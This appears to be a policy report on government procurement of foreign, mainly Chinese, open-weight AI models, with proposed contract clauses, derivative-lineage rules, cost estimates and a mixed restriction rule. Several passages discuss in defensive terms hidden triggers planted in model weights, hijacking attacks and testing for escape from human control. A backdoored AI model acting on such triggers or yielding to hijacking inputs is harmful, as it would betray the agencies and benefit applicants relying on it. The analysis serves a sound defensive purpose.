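Suppose the foreign model saves $20,000 a year. If a serious failure of a food-aid summarizer would cost $500,000, the model is a bad buy only if it adds more than 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of that failure. If a failure in a power grid's control software would cost $1 billion, any added yearly chance above 1 in 50,000 makes the model a bad buy. No test described so far can rule out a risk that small, so the grid operator has to rely partly on what it knows about the developer.

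The difficulty of tracing a model's lineage is a reason to act early. The longer companies build on a model, the more derivatives someone may later have to find, and vendors can often hide which base model they used. But the company that published the original weights is publicly known from the start.

A list is also easy to apply, because a purchasing clerk can follow it without knowing what a trigger is. Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security for a lower initial cost. If Montgomery is right, a rule that relies on buyers to run careful tests will fail where they are least careful.

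The last argument concerns dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report notes that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers operate at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidized computing. The report compares this with the spread of cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted them before the US government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

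Terms can tighten once customers depend on a product. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the Kimi K3 license, which requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A large American cloud company could therefore offer Kimi K3 only on terms negotiated with Moonshot, which its customers might never see.

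### How far those arguments go

Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, published in April by the online magazine War on the Rocks, shares most of these worries but opposes a blanket ban. Fedasiuk notes that people can download DeepSeek and Qwen models from dozens of sites and reach hosted versions through intermediaries. A ban that covered all these routes would also include thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. Fedasiuk would instead require security standards for models on American infrastructure, disclosure of where data goes, and stricter limits for federal contractors.

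This objection is strong against an economy-wide ban but weaker against a purchasing rule, because a government can control what it buys without controlling every download. It still has to know what is in the product. An agency that searched for "Moonshot" in March 2026 would not have found Composer 2, and it might have looked no further because Cursor was known as an American company.

Legislators can extend a list of banned models to cover derivatives, but a ban that broad needs the same lineage records as a rule with conditions. It therefore makes sense to require those records now, whichever rule comes later.

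A list can also forbid a use that carries little risk. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models outright. With the model's help, analysis that usually takes days took hours. An exception process that takes weeks would be too slow for an agency investigating a similar break-in.

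The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents enterprise software companies, makes a broader argument for choice. According to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026), BSA made that appeal in early December 2026, citing lower AI costs across many industries. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), published in August, gives more detailed reasons. It asks agencies to judge systems on performance, security and fitness for purpose, and asks lawmakers to tie responsibility to how an organization deploys and governs a system.

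BSA's members build products with open-weight models, so restrictions would raise their costs. BSA's August post defends open-weight models against closed ones and does not mention China. A government could treat open and closed models equally and still refuse to send case files to a company under a hostile government's authority. BSA also asks for official guidance on checking where models come from, which would help with either kind of rule.

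Dependence on Chinese models needs a separate remedy. The main problem is the lack of a competitive American open-weight model, which the House committees reported and a ban would not fix. Brookings compares the proposal with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

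A buyer can also limit its dependence on one developer by keeping its prompts and test files in a form that works with other models and trying a substitute once a year. This would have helped customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 as much as it would help customers of a Chinese developer. Dependence is still partly a security problem for systems that need constant repairs from the developer, because a hostile government could stop those repairs during a conflict.

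The trigger argument is therefore strongest for systems where one failure would be disastrous. The argument that a list is convenient applies to hosted services, which technicians can identify and block, and to small offices that can't run tests. Neither argument shows that every office should avoid every Chinese model on an isolated server.

### Sample clauses

How strict the clauses are depends on two definitions. A task has high sensitivity if the system handles identifiable personal data or other confidential information, or can change records or send messages. It has low sensitivity if the system handles only public information and a person reads the output before anyone relies on it. A restricted company is one that the buyer's government has listed, or that belongs to a category the government has defined, such as companies controlled by a named country. A German agency could use the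 same clauses with a different list.

The clause on hosted services follows the data:

> **1. Hosting.** The supplier must name every company that runs the model or receives the buyer's data, the countries where each company keeps the data, and the governments that can demand it. The supplier must not give high-sensitivity data to a restricted company, directly or through others, even while building or testing the product. No company may train on the buyer's data or keep it for more than 30 days. If no approved host is available, the request must fail.

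A rule based only on server location would miss a foreign company's servers inside the United States. Fedasiuk proposes barring federal contractors from using models that process data on servers "located in, or accessible to" adversary countries, and would apply the ban to apps that forward data. "Accessible" needs a definition, because otherwise it might cover an American cloud company with one engineer in Shanghai. A workable test is whether a person or company that must obey the foreign government can retrieve a readable copy of the data. Wording that also covers building the product would apply to a vendor that sends real case files to a foreign teacher model before it has anything to sell.

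The clause on weights applies to whoever runs them, which may be the office, a cloud company or a vendor:

> **2. Weights.** The operator must run a fixed version of the model and record the checksum of every file. It must use a weights format that cannot contain programs, and review any code that comes with the model. It must block outside connections that the buyer has not approved. The system must pass the buyer's tests before use and after any change to the model. Software outside the model must limit what the system can read, change or send.

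A contract that holds the operator to one version should still allow urgent repairs. It could let the operator repair a dangerous flaw immediately, but require it to tell the buyer within three days and repeat the tests afterward. For low-sensitivity tasks, the buyer could limit its tests to a short accuracy check.

Safety tests should match the job a model will do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same safety tests for every capable model, whatever its origin, and would allow only models that pass into the US market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. They could reduce serious public dangers, but a model could pass all of them and still leave medical costs out of a case summary. The article also suggests withdrawing a model if later tests find a flaw, which works for a hosted service but not for weights that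 people have already downloaded.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also favors standards that any model could pass, though Remler thinks no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. GLM-5.2's resistance to CAISI's public hijacking attacks suggests that some Chinese models might pass at least one part of such a standard. A standard should report separate results for hijacking, slant and refusals, because an office that uses a model as an internal summarizer may care a great deal about omissions and very little about whether the model refuses to explain hacking.

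The clause on derivatives gives the office the information it needs to choose those tests:

> **3. Derivatives.** The supplier must name the exact version of every model whose weights went into the product, and of every teacher model it knows of or could learn of by asking its own suppliers. It must test the finished product in the form the buyer will use. It must give 30 days' notice before changing the base model, teacher models, compression or host, and it must record which version answered each request. If it makes a false statement, it must pay to replace the product.

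The duty to ask goes further than the federal "reasonable inquiry", which only requires a contractor to look for information it already has. But a vendor could ask honestly and still receive a false answer, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the answer in writing and to have the same right to recover its costs from its own supplier.

Fedasiuk compares disclosure to a nutrition label and concedes that many price-sensitive users would ignore it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls such labels meaningless without public evaluations. A label would probably do little for a caseworker deciding which button to press, but it is more useful to the person who chooses the tests and to a state that has to find every affected product after someone discovers a flaw.

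### Where to draw the line for derivatives

Existing definitions serve other purposes. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The company then takes on the AI Act's duties for its modification. This is a sensible way to decide who must write the documentation, because a company that does that much training knows things about the model that the original developer does not.

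The European threshold would give strange results as a test of lineage. Cursor reportedly used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5, which is about nine times the threshold. If crossing the threshold ended a model's lineage, Cursor could leave Kimi off Composer 2's label, even though Composer 2 started with about a trillion of Moonshot's weights. The training that turned Llama 2 into the math model Llemma also used slightly more than a third as many tokens as Llama 2's original training, yet a comparison of the weights still linked the two models.

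Model licenses differ in how they treat models trained on another model's outputs. Google's terms for Gemma 3 count a model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly. Meta's Llama 3.1 license requires a company that distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin the model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT license and expressly allows people to train other models on its outputs. Developers write these terms to control their products or get credit for them, so a purchasing rule that borrowed them would treat identical training methods differently depending on who owned the teacher model.

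A purchasing rule could instead use this cut-off. A model is a derivative by weights if its training began with another model's weights, or if its maker merged or compressed those weights or attached an adapter to them. This status passes through every later generation, however much training follows. A model is a derivative by distillation if its maker deliberately trained it on another model's outputs or probabilities, and this status lasts for one generation. Chatbot answers that a developer happened to collect from the web do not count.

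Models built from another model's weights deserve stricter treatment than distilled models because base models pass on more of their behavior than teachers do, and investigators can check the link when they have both files. Knowing a distilled model's teacher mainly helps the buyer decide what to test for. The rule sets no minimum share of training data from a teacher, because the Taiwan experiment showed that even a few of a teacher's answers can have a large effect. It goes back only one generation so that a long chain of teachers can't make the same model count as both Chinese and American.

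| Case | Result under this cut-off |
|---|---|
| R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained | Derivative of DeepSeek-R1 by weights |
| Composer 2, after heavy training by Cursor | Derivative of Kimi K2.5 by weights |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Derivative of Llama by weights and of R1 by distillation; DeepSeek is its developer |
| A vendor's American model trained on summaries by R1 | Derivative of R1 by distillation only |
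| Kimi K2, which follows DeepSeek-V3's published design | Not a derivative of DeepSeek-V3 on that ground |
| An American model with an adapter from a Chinese company | Derivative of both the model and the adapter by weights |
| A payroll program written with a DeepSeek coding tool | Not a derivative, because it contains no model |

A list should cover whoever trained a model as well as whoever made its base model. The DeepSeek Llama model began as Meta's, but DeepSeek changed the weights and so had an opportunity to plant a trigger.

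Rules for derivative models are harder to apply when the teacher model is disputed. US officials allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, but according to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot denies distilling K3 from any other model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the same article, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and switched it off for about half of that time. Uren notes that even Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance.

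A vendor that uses K3 should report this as a disputed claim. The office's decision would not depend on who was right, because knowing the teacher model would change only which tests the office runs. Claims about stolen outputs can go to a court or, as *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests, to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property. An open letter from AI companies, which Microsoft published in July 2026, asks for targeted legal remedies instead of broad limits on distillation.

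### The clauses in the benefits office

Suppose the office has two jobs for the foreign model, whose developer is a restricted company. The first, rewriting public leaflets about food aid in plain language, has low sensitivity. The second, summarizing case files, has high sensitivity even if the system can't change a record. The table applies clauses 1 to 3 and assumes that no other host or vendor is a restricted company.

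| Form | May it rewrite public leaflets? | May it summarize case files? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | Yes, from a device and account with no access to case files | No, because a restricted company would receive the files |
| Third-party-hosted | Yes, once the cloud company names everyone who receives the text | Yes, if the cloud company fixes the version and the system passes the office's tests |
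| Self-hosted | Yes, after staff check the files | Yes, on an isolated server, after the office's tests |
| Vendor's fine-tuned product | Yes, once the vendor names the base and hosts | Yes, if the finished product passes tests for weaknesses known in the base |
| Distilled model with a different base | Yes, once the vendor names the base, hosts and known teachers | Yes, if it also passes tests for the teacher's omissions and the vendor sent no real files to the developer |

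A "yes" for case files covers only a system that returns text to a caseworker. If the office wants an agent that can correct addresses, it needs to run new tests and add software that holds each change until a person approves it. An American model would need the same limits, because clause 2 applies regardless of who trained the weights.

Suppose the vendor changes only its product's name, from "Qwen Casework" to "Liberty Casework". The hosts, checksums, base, test results and permissions stay the same, so the answers in the table don't change. Someone checking names against a list might have caught the product before the change and missed it afterward. The clauses still rely on the vendor to answer honestly about the base, but a false answer would make it liable for replacing the product.

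Whether a use is allowed can depend on where the same weights run. The office may summarize case files with them on its own server or in the domestic cloud, but not through the developer's service. If the vendor moves from one domestic cloud to another, the use may still be allowed, but the vendor must give notice, and the office must repeat its tests if the new host runs a compressed copy, because Perplexity's retrained R1 became censored again when it was compressed.

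### Contracts and agencies that could carry the clauses

The federal government could introduce most of this without a new law. In its April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, the White House budget office already tells agencies to stop vendors from training public models on nonpublic government data without consent, and to avoid vendor lock-in. The office could add the three clauses to the memo as standard text and let agencies set stricter terms for sensitive work.

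The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, could add the clauses to those contracts. State and local governments can also buy information technology through GSA's main contracts, so the benefits office could get the clauses without negotiating them itself. The office would still have to add its own requirements for state data and its own practice files.

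In March 2026, GSA also announced a partnership with CAISI to support USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal employees. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes USAi as a secure generative AI platform that also helps agencies buy AI. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI will help develop guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring how they perform afterward. Agencies could use these guidelines and tools to write the tests in clause 2, with those for hijacking and omissions among the first.

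Guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent, can become binding through contracts. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites SP 800-171, which began as advice on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information and is now a requirement for defense contractors. Instructions on checksums, safe file formats and reviewing a model's code could become binding in the same way fairly quickly, because the methods already exist. A standard for hidden triggers would take longer, because nobody yet knows how well the available scanners would work against a skilled attacker.

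Cloud companies are well placed to test a model once for many customers, but buyers can't assume that they do. Remler notes that Microsoft had publicly claimed to have tested DeepSeek-R1 but now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to evaluate the risks. Remler recommends in *Red Lines* that the Commerce Department set testing practices for cloud companies that offer models from untrusted developers.

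Test results also need to be published while they are still useful. Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the government did not release the results for months. *Red Lines* proposes publishing risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours. That deadline might suit a short first assessment, though a careful search for triggers would take longer. The clauses should therefore accept results from any qualified tester, so that a delay in Washington does not leave an office without a usable model.

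GSA or a state could publish a list of products that have passed, so that small offices could look up an exact version, host and set of permissions as easily as they now look up a banned company. Each entry should expire when the supplier changes the product, because a good result for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

### Who would pay

Vendors would do much of the new work, and customers would eventually pay for it. Suppose a vendor spends 100 hours on lineage records and initial tests, then 30 hours on each of four major changes in the first year. At $100 an hour, the 220 hours would cost $22,000. A vendor with 50 customers could recover that by charging each $440, while a vendor with one customer would have to charge it the full amount. The clauses would therefore favor established vendors unless small ones could use shared tests.

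The office has costs that a vendor cannot remove. If staff spend 40 hours writing practice files and ten minutes checking each of 600 summaries, the work takes 140 hours and costs $7,000 at $50 an hour. Under these assumptions, checking summaries could cost an office more than its share of the vendor's paperwork. Much of that checking would also be necessary with an American model, so not all of its cost comes from allowing a foreign one.

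Taxpayers would pay for public testing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a strong testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. If 10,000 public offices relied on the results, that would be $6,000 per office each year, although businesses would benefit too. Developers and cloud companies could pay part of the cost through fees, as long as they could not choose a lenient tester.

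A developer ban has costs too, though they are easier to overlook. Buyers pay more if the permitted model is more expensive, and contractors have to search their products for banned components. If an office saves $20,000 a year with the foreign model, that would cover its own checking and its share of a large vendor's costs, but if it saves only $2,000, it might reasonably choose a well-tested alternative.

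### A rule that uses both

A mixed rule would add a developer list in the two places where it does the most good:

> **4. Restricted companies.** Staff and suppliers must not use a restricted company's hosted service for government work. A critical system must not contain weights that a restricted company trained, even if someone has since renamed them or trained them further.

The ban on hosted services changes only one answer in the office's table. Caseworkers could no longer use the developer's service to rewrite public leaflets. They would lose little, because they could use the same weights through a domestic cloud. In return, technicians could block the service on every device, and no caseworker would have to decide whether a document was public enough to send.

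This list should cover a category of companies instead of one brand. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* contrasts the Kaspersky ban with a January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, which covers specified technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A hosting ban that named only DeepSeek would let agencies switch to Moonshot, as the DHS order does. Naming one company makes more sense when the evidence is about that company, such as proven ties to a foreign military.

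A critical system here is one where a single wrong output could cause deaths, a major outage or serious military harm before anyone could stop it. Permission limits cannot make such a system safe enough, and a more expensive model costs little compared with the possible loss. A defense agency might go further and refuse models deliberately distilled from a restricted company's model, since nobody has established whether a trigger can pass from the original model to the distilled one. The benefits office's summarizer would not count as critical, because a caseworker can compare its output with the file and an applicant can appeal.

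The boundary will sometimes be hard to enforce. As Remler points out, code that a startup writes may later end up with a defense contractor. Clause 4 would keep a restricted company's weights out of the contractor's critical system, but not code that one of the company's models had written years earlier. The contractor should review all code for security before adding it to such a system, whether a person or a model wrote it, and agencies could forbid using restricted models to write new code for that system.

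The rule also needs a standing exception for research and emergency security work on isolated machines. An agency could then use a model such as GLM-5.2 to examine an attack within the hour, as long as it kept the model away from its live systems and recorded its work. Officials should publish their reasons for restricting a company, give it a way to respond and review the decision every year or two. Companies change owners and move between countries, so an old list could bar companies that no longer pose the risk and miss new ones that do.
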